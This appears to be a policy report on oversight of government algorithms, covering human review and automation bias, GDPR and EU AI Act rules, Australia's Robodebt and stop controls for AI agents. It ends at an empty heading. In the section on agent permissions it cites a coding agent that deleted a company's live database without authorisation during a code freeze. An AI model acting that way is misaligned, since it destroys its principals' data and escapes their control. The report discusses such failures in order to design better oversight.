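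An agency can also revise an assessment. Nobody in 2013 could be sure how many claimants would ignore a MiDAS questionnaire, but within a few months the agency could have counted the unanswered ones. If it had predicted that 10 per cent of claimants would not reply, a true figure of 60 per cent would have given staff a reason to stop. Without a prediction, the director could still say in her testimony that the system "did what we thought it was to do".

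An assessment can be worse than none if managers treat a low rating as permission to drop checks they would otherwise have made. This risk is smaller if the assessor describes the consequences of an error as well as scoring them. For each kind of mistake, she can write down how the affected person finds out, what the state takes and when, and what the person must do to get it back. Officials could have done this for all three failed systems without knowing any error rates. They would have found the 30-day limit in Michigan, the full repayment in the Netherlands and the ban on new evidence in South Africa, provided they looked at the rules around the software as well as the software itself.

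Showing that assessments work would require comparing their ratings with results. Agencies would have to report, for every system, how many decisions they reversed, how much they repaid and how long people waited. They would also need to check a random sample of cases in which nobody complained, because people who never saw a notice do not appeal. Serious harm from a low-tier system would be evidence that its rating was wrong, but little harm from a high-tier system would be weaker evidence, because the extra safeguards may have prevented harm.

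The SNAP systems offer a better test because states are adopting them at different times. Researchers could measure how wrongful refusals and delays changed in Michigan and Nevada after the software arrived and compare this with the change in states that had not yet bought it, adjusting for the new penalties and eligibility rules. If each state published a forecast of the harm before using the software, researchers could also see which officials had judged it correctly.

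## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

State officials answer doubts about their new food stamp software by saying that a caseworker still makes every decision. Canada's directive and many data protection laws also rely on human review. Review works only if the person notices when the software is wrong and accepts its answer when it is right. Researchers have tested whether people can do both, and most of the results are discouraging.

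### What 41 policies ask of people

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green sorted 41 documents by the safeguard each relied on. They were 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk scores used in courts and child protection.

| Safeguard | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
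| Limits on decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| A person with discretion to depart from the output | 14 | Canada's directive |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | A Washington State law on facial recognition |

Green thinks all three fail. A limit on solely automated decisions does not cover the many public systems in which an official already makes the final decision, and an agency can avoid the limit by having someone click "approve". Some of these laws let people ask for human review after the decision, but that puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom do not know they can ask.

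Giving officials discretion does not help if they use it badly. London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they were. American judges tend to make the opposite mistake, often overriding recommendations to release defendants, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

None of the seven documents that call for "meaningful" involvement defines it, but together they say a reviewer should be free to override the system, understand how it works and weigh all the other evidence. Most judges are already free to override these systems. Explanations of a system's output often lead people to trust the output more, even when it is wrong. People also keep deferring to automated advice after being trained and explicitly told to check it.

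Green's other complaint is that these policies protect the people who buy the systems. Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline, although neither had chosen the system.

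The Wisconsin Supreme Court similarly relied on judges' discretion in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It let judges consult the COMPAS risk score at sentencing, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge.

### Approving the arrangement before anyone uses it

Green would replace these safeguards with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report justifying the system. Green thinks society should rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the software becomes, so the agency must first show that its use is not one of these. It then assesses how much discretion the decision needs, and how far it can trust the algorithm given what is at stake.

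| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide | Only people decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide |

Where the table lists "mainly or only people", the algorithm may assist only if experiments show that people decide better with it. Green suggests running these experiments first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use the system. The agency would also have to keep monitoring how staff respond to it after launch.

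In the second stage the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the system until they approve it. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments must get the city council's approval for surveillance technology after a public meeting. Federal agencies could publish the report for comment, as they do with new regulations.

Under the proposal, a benefits agency that uses a fraud score could no longer answer critics by saying that an investigator makes the final decision. It would have to show that investigators make better decisions with the score than without it.

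The approval stage is less convincing as a protection, because a council might easily approve a fraud detector that burdens an unpopular group. Small agencies would also struggle to pay for experiments, though several could share the results if they bought the same product. The demand for a test is the stronger part of the proposal, but how strong depends on how badly reviewers perform.

### Two ways for a reviewer to go wrong

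A reviewer can err by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Psychologists call the first error "automation bias", which means accepting a machine's output despite other evidence that should have led one to reject it. They call the second "algorithm aversion", which means preferring human judgement even when the algorithm is plainly more accurate. The two need opposite remedies, because a warning not to trust the computer may reduce automation bias but worsen algorithm aversion.

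In a 2019 experiment, Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked people to predict how risky defendants were. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than those who did not, but a good deal less accurately than the algorithm alone. The recommendations reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but their effect on high-risk defendants differed by race.

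Both sides can cite this result, because people predicted better with the score than without it, but worse than the algorithm alone. The same review describes an experiment in which participants changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing the advice, which suggests that many reviewers hardly use it.

People may also be more likely to follow advice that fits their stereotypes. In two Dutch experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told it came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. But in the second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.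 A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show this pattern. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

*Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people detect wrong recommendations. Participants decided 30 applications for asylum or a residence permit, based on the rules of the Dutch immigration service. Some had no help, some saw a machine learning model's suggestion and its degree of certainty, and some saw a suggestion from a program of written rules that they could read. The researchers made half of the suggestions wrong.

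| Correct decisions out of 30 | No help | Machine learning | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who had applied for a Dutch permit themselves | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| Other participants | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| All | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 15 out of 30, so the participants were not following the suggestions blindly. Their improvement is odd, since advice that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question is no better than a coin toss. The written rules may have helped by showing people which facts mattered. Even the best group got nearly three cases in 30 wrong, and the table does not separate mistakes made by following bad suggestions from those made by rejecting good ones. Most of the participants were master's students, and unlike real officials, they could not ask for more information when in doubt.

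Professional experience doesn't remove the problem. Dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer, according to research cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). But some officials in real agencies do catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied Allegheny County's child protection hotline during a period when a fault showed workers the wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could compare the score with the caller's allegations.

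Judges differ in the same way. In the bail research by Angelova and colleagues, the few judges whose overrides improved on the algorithm seem to have made more use of relevant information it lacked. Such information gives a reviewer a chance of seeing where the machine went wrong. Without it, the reviewer has to make better judgments than the machine from the same inputs.

### A trial in which review worked

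The most encouraging recent evidence comes from debt cases in Los Angeles. When a person sued for a debt does not respond, the court can issue a "default judgment" for the collector, but it must first check that the papers meet a list of legal requirements. Only 6 per cent of defendants in these cases respond, so this check is often a defendant's only protection. Staff have about four minutes for each file, which averages 55 pages.

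Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first audited 188 cases that the court had granted. In 4 per cent, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, and in 10 per cent the amount should have been lower. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had major defects and the court had rejected none of the six, so human review can be a formality even without AI.

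The researchers then built an assistant with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model that newer ones have since surpassed. It recommends whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the passage it relied on, with a link to the page. They trained 66 law students, gave each 12 cases, and showed the recommendations to a randomly chosen half of the students. These students were right about 5 percentage points more often and spent 26 per cent less time on each requirement.

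| Share of correct answers | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is too old | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

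On six of the seven requirements, the students and the assistant together did better than either alone, though their margin over the assistant was small and may be due to chance. On the last requirement in the table, the students made the assistant's answers slightly worse.

In the trial, unaided students checking for major defects wrongly rejected 18 per cent of the valid cases, while students with the assistant wrongly rejected 9 per cent. Students with the assistant also caught slightly more of the defective cases, nine out of 11 compared with eight. They noticed most of the assistant's errors. They accepted some wrong answers on points that unaided students got right, but gained more from its correct answers than they lost.

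This is a favourable setting for review. Each requirement has a definite answer somewhere in the file, and it is quicker to check a quotation than to find it. The students also had ten minutes a case and an explicit checklist, which court staff do not have. An official who sees a 70 per cent risk of reoffending cannot check that figure against a page in the file. Most other experiments also differ from office work because they mainly use artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out.

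### How a reviewer can add errors

Suppose a system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks every decision and corrects 20 of the errors, but she also overturns 3 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, which is about 28. That leaves 30 old errors and about 28 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to about 58.

Her record does not look bad. She caught two errors in five and made the right call on 97 per cent of the correct decisions. But there are 19 times as many correct decisions as wrong ones, so a small rate of mistakes on them outweighs a large rate of success on the errors. Review reduces the number of errors only if

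e × c > (1 − e) × w

where e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. Here the left side is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 and the right side is 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0285.

The table changes one thing at a time.

| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
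| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| The reviewer above | 20 | 28 | 58 |
| She wrongly overturns 1 per cent instead of 3 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| She corrects 35 errors instead of 20 | 35 | 28 | 43 |
| She sees only 200 doubtful cases, which contain 40 of the errors | 16 | 5 | 39 |
| The machine makes 100 errors instead of 50 | 40 | 27 | 87 |

In the last row she helps a little, cutting errors from 100 to 87. If her habits stay the same, review helps only when the machine is wrong in more than about 7 per cent of cases. If it were wrong in 1 per cent, she would raise the number of errors from 10 to about 36. Better software therefore makes the same reviewer less useful, unless she learns to overturn fewer decisions. Her task also gets harder, because the mistakes are rarer and the system usually does better than she does. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging an AI system's output,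 in which it was difficult to give them useful help when they knew the system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

The calculation counts all errors equally, but an agency may not. If the reviewer sees only refusals, overturning one wrongly pays someone who did not qualify, while overturning one correctly pays someone who did. A department that thinks a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong payment could reasonably accept 58 milder errors in place of 50. This is an argument for reviewing refusals and letting approvals through, as Canada's immigration department does.

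The number of times the reviewer disagrees with the machine is almost no guide to whether she is useful. She overturned 48 decisions, close to the 50 that a perfect reviewer would have overturned, but the count doesn't show whether she overturned the right ones.

### What the law counts as human involvement

The European right to refuse automated decisions, set out in Article 22 of the GDPR, covers only those "based solely on automated processing". There are exceptions where a law authorises the decision, a contract requires it, or the person has explicitly consented. Most disputes are about whether a decision was "solely" automated.

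European data protection regulators have advised that a person's involvement must be more than "a token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office has advised that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22. Both treat constant agreement with the machine as a warning sign. That is sensible if officials agree because they are not reading the files, but reviewers given a target for disagreement could meet it with bad overrides.

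In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives the score "draws strongly" on it. On that reasoning, a benefits agency could not avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by passing a score to an official who nearly always follows it.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since permitted automated decisions more widely, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. Since 5 February 2026, a new Article 22C has allowed anyone subject to a significant decision that is solely automated to get information about it, make representations, have a person intervene and contest the outcome (Samiul Huq, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, 2026).

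The safeguards in Article 22C apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Suppose a council refuses two applications for a housing grant. A program refuses the first on its own, so the applicant has all four rights. An official refuses the second after reading the same program's recommendation, so that applicant has none of them, though she may have an ordinary right of appeal. If the official is no better at spotting errors than the reviewer in the calculation, the second applicant has lost protection and gained very little.

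Someone affected by a decision may not know that a program was involved. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights raised this problem in September 2026 and called for a dedicated AI Act, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to Parliament, has put automated decisions by public bodies on its list of new projects. The Information Commissioner's Office has consulted on draft guidance that, according to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026), would have employers thoroughly assess how much people are involved and take care before letting a tool make final decisions about job applicants.

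### The duty to ask whether the tool works

Huq argues that an older rule of English public law already covers decisions that an official makes with a machine's help. The rule comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council had decided to keep its selective grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace them. He thought the council could not select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords ruled against him. For Lord Diplock, the issue was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

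Applied to software, the duty would cover more than the facts of a claimant's case. If an official relies heavily on a fraud score, the authority should have found out whether the score suits the purpose and how reliable it is. How much it must find out would depend on the statute and on how much weight officials give the score. *AI in local decision making old duties new risks*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, similarly warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain where its key inputs came from or how good they are.

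The courts do not apply the Tameside duty strictly, however. An authority mostly decides for itself what to look into, and a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where basic rights are at risk. Huq thinks the present test is adequate, because once an authority relies heavily on a system, it may be irrational for the authority not to know whether the system works.

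The argument closes part of the gap, since it applies whether or not an official signed the decision. It would do little for people who never learn that a score existed, because they have no reason to sue. It also concerns the system's quality, which an authority could know well without knowing how often its staff catch the system's mistakes. An authority that defends its decisions by citing human review would seem to need to know both.

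### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design must let them understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the public body using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities.

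These duties apply from December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III. They respond to several of the failures Green describes, and requiring two separate checks could have helped the man in Detroit. But Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether the overseers catch errors. Making someone aware of automation bias is also a weak remedy if the bias persists after training.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, criticise the Act for asserting without evidence that oversight works and for leaving standards bodies to define it. They distinguish control, which prevents a failure before or while a system runs, from oversight, which mostly detects and corrects failures afterwards. An official who approves each payment is meant to exercise control, but if she has eight seconds for each one, she exercises none, and the agency would learn more from an auditor who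 properly examines a few hundred past payments. Manheim and Homewood accept that a person in the loop can work, but want the organisation to explain why its particular arrangement does.

### The assessors who could not override

Since November 2025, the Australian government has required aged-care assessors to use the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much home support an older person gets. An assessor interviews the person and records the answers, and the tool turns them into a funding level. According to iTnews, assessors could not override the tool's result, and many people who asked for a new assessment because their health had got worse were given less support than before.

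A Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating complaints at the time. Without the total number of assessments, this figure does not show how often the tool was wrong, and it leaves out everyone who did not ask for a review. But if someone's health has declined and the tool gives her a lower level of support, an assessor visiting her at home could recognise that as a probable mistake.

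The assessor is involved in each of these decisions in the ordinary sense, but she would not count as a safeguard under the European regulators' guidance because she cannot change the outcome. Staff under the proposed disability budgets were in a similar position, since they could not amend what the I-CAN tool produced.

Senators from several parties responded with a bill that would let assessors override the tool and require it to "support, not replace" their professional judgement. The Senate passed the bill, but by mid-2026 the lower house had not.

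A serious argument against the bill is that free overrides could make the results worse overall, by the same calculation as for the reviewer. Two assessors may rate the same person differently, and some will be more generous than others, which is one reason governments adopt such tools. But assessors, like the better bail judges and the Allegheny workers, have information that the software lacks. The government could test whether overrides help by letting only some assessors override the software, and having experienced clinicians assess a sample of both groups' clients without knowing the result.

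### Designs with evidence behind them

Asking an official to commit to a view before she sees the machine's is among the better-supported designs. Green cites two studies in which such prompts improved the decisions that people and algorithms made together. In one of them, with 199 participants, designs that made people stop and think reduced over-reliance more than explaining the output did, but participants liked those designs least. An official who judges every case first also saves no time, so an agency could reserve the method for decisions where an error would do lasting damage.

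Good evidence also supports giving reviewers something they can check. Explanations that only describe the machine's reasoning tend to increase trust whether or not the machine is right. But Worledge and colleagues cite research in which explanations that help people verify an answer reduced over-reliance, and their own trial suggests the same. The readable rules in the Dutch immigration experiment may have worked for this reason too.

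Working conditions also affect how much reviewers rely on the machine. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too much on automated advice, while having to account for their decisions to others made them rely on it less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overseers train on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and that overriding it should not harm their careers when managers count how many cases staff get through. These proposals are sensible but untested, and training has so far reduced automation bias without removing it.

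Sending reviewers only the cases where the system has low confidence did well in the calculation, but it works only if those are the cases the system is likely to get wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of how public services can check their AI, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not only on how competent the reviewers are. If a system makes mistakes with high confidence about people who are paid in cash, for example, no reviewer will see those cases.

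Random audits can find such errors because they select cases regardless of the system's confidence. In the example, an auditor who took a random sample of the 952 decisions that the reviewer left alone would find that about 3 per cent were wrong. The case for audits rests on this kind of calculation, because none of the experiments described here tested whether audits make reviewers better.

The agency can check whether the review improves decisions with even less work. A reviewer changes the result only when she overrides the machine, so someone needs to re-examine only the 48 cases she overturned, without being told whether the machine or the reviewer gave each answer. If 20 of the overrides were right and 28 were wrong, the agency should change the arrangement. It should repeat the check from time to time because reviewers' habits change. Judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk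 tool's recommendations but later returned to their earlier habits.

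## Does a stop control work once a service depends on the system?

An agency may have to switch off faulty software, so many proposals for public AI ask for a stop control, or "kill switch". Stopping a system is hardest when people live on the money it pays out. In South Africa, the government argues that even human review would paralyse its monthly grant. Switching off the grant's automated checks without replacing them could stop the payments altogether.

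### The parts of a stop control

Suppose a program that decides housing benefit starts refusing everyone whose surname contains a hyphen. To stop the harm, the agency needs five things:

1. A signal. Somebody has to notice the refusals, through complaints, staff reports or a routine count.
2. A person with the power to stop the program, whom staff can name and reach, and who will not suffer for using it.
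3. A technical means of halting it, or of halting only the refusals.
4. A fallback that keeps the benefit going in the meantime.
5. Repair. The agency has to find the people it has already refused and pay them, including those who never complained.

A stop button gives an overseer the means to halt a system, but not the authority to use it. The EU's AI Act requires both for high-risk systems. American agencies can waive the fail-safe that memorandum M-25-21 calls for if it would unacceptably impede critical operations, so the duty to stop a system may be weakest where an agency depends on it most.

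Once a service depends on a system, the hardest part of stopping it is usually providing a fallback. Australia's disability scheme receives more than 660,000 claims a day. At five minutes a claim, a clerk could process about 90 a day, so replacing the programs would take more than 7,000 clerks, and no agency keeps that many in reserve. The agency could instead decide which mistakes to tolerate for a few days, for example by paying every claim under $200 and checking a sample later. Someone should settle that limit before an emergency, while there is still time to debate it.

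### What Robodebt did

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. The overview by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes how officials recovered such debts before Robodebt. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, compared people's declared income with tax records. Each year its staff examined about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies, and could ask employers for details before they raised a debt.

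The new scheme began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. When the computer found a discrepancy, it sent the person a letter with instructions to explain it on a website. If they did not reply, or confirmed the annual figure, the program spread their income evenly over the period their employer had reported, often a whole year. It then calculated a debt, often with a 10 per cent penalty. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its staff used to review in a year.

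The government expected the package containing the scheme to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years, mostly through these debts.

### How averaging created a false debt

Australian law bases these benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, so that help arrives when they need it. Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, or $2,000 a fortnight, and claims nothing. She then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights. For simplicity, assume the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100.

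| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What the program assumed she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due if the assumption were true | None claimed | $50 |
| False overpayment | None | $450 |

The false overpayment comes to $5,850 over 13 fortnights, and the penalty raises the debt to $6,435. She had reported her income correctly every time and received exactly what she was legally entitled to.

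Refining the program could not have fixed this method, because an annual total does not show when the money was earned. Someone who earned $26,000 could have worked steadily all year or been busy for only six months. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but people who spend part of a year on unemployment benefit are among the least likely to do that.

She could have cleared the debt with payslips, but the scheme went back about five years, and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had put through the online system.

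### Five years of warnings

Doubts about the scheme's legality arose before it existed, inside the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy.

| When | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and policy staff agreed | The proposal that Cabinet ministers approved in March 2015 left out averaging and said no new law was needed |
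| 2015 | Most people in the pilots did not make contact | Launched the online system without a proper evaluation |
| December 2016 | The national council of welfare charities told the minister that averaging gave inaccurate results | Paused the online system in January 2017 and later resumed it |
| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members had set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove them | Followed the rulings in those cases and otherwise ignored them |
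| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said the law did not permit averaging | Never had the draft finalised |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors said averaging could not prove the debt of a woman who was suing | Chose to recalculate her debt to nil, and sought the Solicitor-General's advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, agreed that averaging alone was not enough | Stopped raising debts on averaging alone on 19 November |

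Later that month, in a case the government had agreed to settle, the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not show that a debt existed. The commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017, nearly three years earlier.

### Which part of the stop control failed

There were warning signs about Robodebt, and the technical means to stop it existed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records that the department paused the online system in January 2017 to fix problems with the rollout. Staff could also have gone back to examining 20,000 files a year. Nobody relied on Robodebt for rent or food, and stopping it would not have interrupted any payments. It kept running because the government's budget forecast, and only that, depended on it.

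The second part failed. People who could have stopped the scheme or passed on the warnings they received did neither. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, lays much of the blame on heads of in-house legal divisions who did not pass on their staff's doubts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that in 2015 one official had intentionally misled staff who were preparing the proposal for ministers, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. It cleared the other four people it investigated, and said it lacked the admissible evidence to seek prosecutions.

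The second deception bears directly on the pause. The Ombudsman was investigating whether the scheme was lawful. Officials first gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, they gave him the 2014 warning but falsely claimed that the scheme had changed since. In April 2017 he reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and the department resumed. Ministers then cited his report against critics. So a stop control also needs a restart rule that requires someone independent, who has seen all the papers, to answer the objection that led to the pause.

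Correcting individual cases may even have helped keep the scheme going. When a tribunal set aside a debt, the department fixed that person's case, but few others could use the ruling because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. When the woman sued in 2019, clearing her debt offered a way to avoid a judgment that would have applied to everyone. An agency can therefore run an honest appeals process without learning anything from it.

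In 2020, the government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled the debts that others had not yet paid. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people and puts the total bill at $2.4 billion after a further settlement in 2025. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (AIhub, 2023) estimates that the scheme, which was meant to save money, had cost about $565 million by 2023. Refunds could not undo all the harm, and the press had reported a young man's suicide by early 2017.

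### What the Royal Commission recommended

The commission's Recommendation 17.1 asks the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. Under it, people affected would have a clear path to review, departments would explain on their websites in plain language how the automation works, and independent experts would be able to examine the rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 asks the government to consider setting up or expanding a body to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use.

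Publishing the rules would have helped, because welfare groups spotted the averaging problem within three months of the full launch and could have raised it in 2015 if the department had shown them the method. The proposed auditor would have been less useful on its own, because recommendation 17.2 does not mention a power to suspend a system. Without that power, the auditor might have been ignored, just as the department could ignore the tribunal members who were right about averaging.

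Some of the less prominent recommendations would do more to get warnings to people who can act on them. Officials would have to finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. Under that rule, a named official would have had to record why the 2018 draft was shelved by that November, a year before the scheme ended. The commission also wanted department heads to be told of significant tribunal rulings, and debt recovery to stop while a person disputes the debt, unless a law expressly allows recovery to continue.

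The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. In a 2024 consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government*, the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 pieces of Australian legislation that already allowed automated decisions, with varying safeguards, and said work on a common framework would inform its thinking on the audit body. Parliament passed its 2026 disability law while the government was still developing that framework. Carney argues that the reforms so far have restored ways to correct individual errors but neglected harm caused by a whole system, the kind the Robodebt tribunals could not stop.

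### How Oregon gave up a risk score

Oregon dropped an algorithm with much less trouble. From 2018 its child abuse hotline used a risk score modelled on Allegheny County's. According to the Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety Along the Life of a Case* (2019), about 90 per cent of hotline screeners had completed the training and were using the tool by July 2019. On 19 May 2022 the department told them it would stop using the tool at the end of June.

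Accounts differ on why Oregon dropped its tool. Ho and Burke (2022), in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, note that the announcement came weeks after their news agency reported that Allegheny's tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children, and that the department mentioned reducing disparities in its email. In Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use of Child Abuse* (2022), a spokesman denied any link with the coverage and said the score could not fit into a new screening method that relied on information about the particular family.

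Whatever its reason for stopping, the department already had a fallback. It had been developing the new method with an outside organisation, and hotline workers had always been free to depart from the score, so they could keep making the decisions without it. Robodebt, by contrast, was designed to replace its staff's judgement, and most of its savings came from doing so.

Oregon planned its replacement, though, so the case is little guide to how the department would have coped with a sudden fault. A better guide is the state's other algorithm, which helped to decide when foster children could go home. The department had paused it months earlier because the data were inadequate, and the spokesman did not expect it to resume soon. But it was a pilot, and services seldom depend on pilots. Amsterdam was in the same position when it shelved its welfare fraud model three months after a trial.

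### When the system acts in many steps

Robodebt repeated one calculation, so officials could stop it between debt letters. An AI agent may change several records to finish a task, and stopping it partway can leave someone worse off than if it had finished or never started.

Suppose an agent is moving a widow from a carer's benefit to a pension. It closes the old benefit and tells the housing office that her income has changed. Before it can open the pension, an official notices a fault elsewhere and stops every agent. The widow now has no income, and nobody can recall the message to the housing office. Much of this harm comes from the order of the steps. If the agent opened the pension first, an interruption would leave her with two payments for a while, which is easier to put right. The agency could also group linked steps so that the computer either completes them all or reverses them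 all. It needs two kinds of stop, one that halts everything at once and one that lets agents finish cases in progress but not start new ones.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, recommend putting checks before irreversible actions and give a formula for spacing the other checks. If each step is right with probability p, given that all the earlier ones were, a run of L steps is entirely right with probability of at least p^L. The agency chooses the lowest probability it will accept and finds the longest run that meets it. In the paper's example, steps that are 95 per cent reliable and a target of 50 per cent allow 13 steps between checks. A government would want a stricter target, which would make the runs much shorter.

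| Reliability of each step | Steps allowed if half of runs must be faultless | If 90 per cent must be | If 99 per cent must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| 99% | 68 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 105 | 10 |

The formula is conservative because it counts a run as faulty even if the agent later corrects its mistake. Still, small error rates add up quickly. If the agency wanted 99 per cent of runs to be free of error, an agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right could take only one step before a check.

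### Permissions that run out

An agency can also limit what an agent can do before anyone has to stop it. In an opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky proposes that every public-service agent have an "authority budget". It would list the records the agent may read, the changes it may propose, the companies that may receive information from it and the decisions that need an official's approval. Permissions would be narrow and temporary, and software outside the agent would enforce them. An assistant that fetches documents could not suspend a grant just because it can reach the database. Officials would have to show that they can withdraw access at once without the agent's cooperation.

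Enforcement from outside the agent matters because an instruction works only if the agent follows it. Li and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a company's live database without authorisation during a code freeze. If the agent had lacked the technical access to delete anything, the freeze would not have depended on its obedience.

A kill switch leaves a system running until somebody acts, whereas a permission that lapses after three months stops the system unless somebody renews it. If Robodebt's authority had lapsed every year, an official would have had to sign for it again in 2017, 2018 and 2019, with the legal advice attached. Somebody could forget a renewal and payments would stop, though warnings before the deadline and a tested fallback would reduce that risk. It is harder to prevent renewal from becoming a formality.

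*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that controlling which resources an agent can reach does not settle whose authority it acts under. It proposes registering each agent under a responsible person and giving it a legal instrument that computers check as it acts. Cancelling the agent's authority would then serve as a "legal kill switch". For example, if officials cancelled an agent's authority to close files, any file it closed afterwards would clearly have no legal basis, even if a technical fault had left its access open.

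### Systems that accept being switched off

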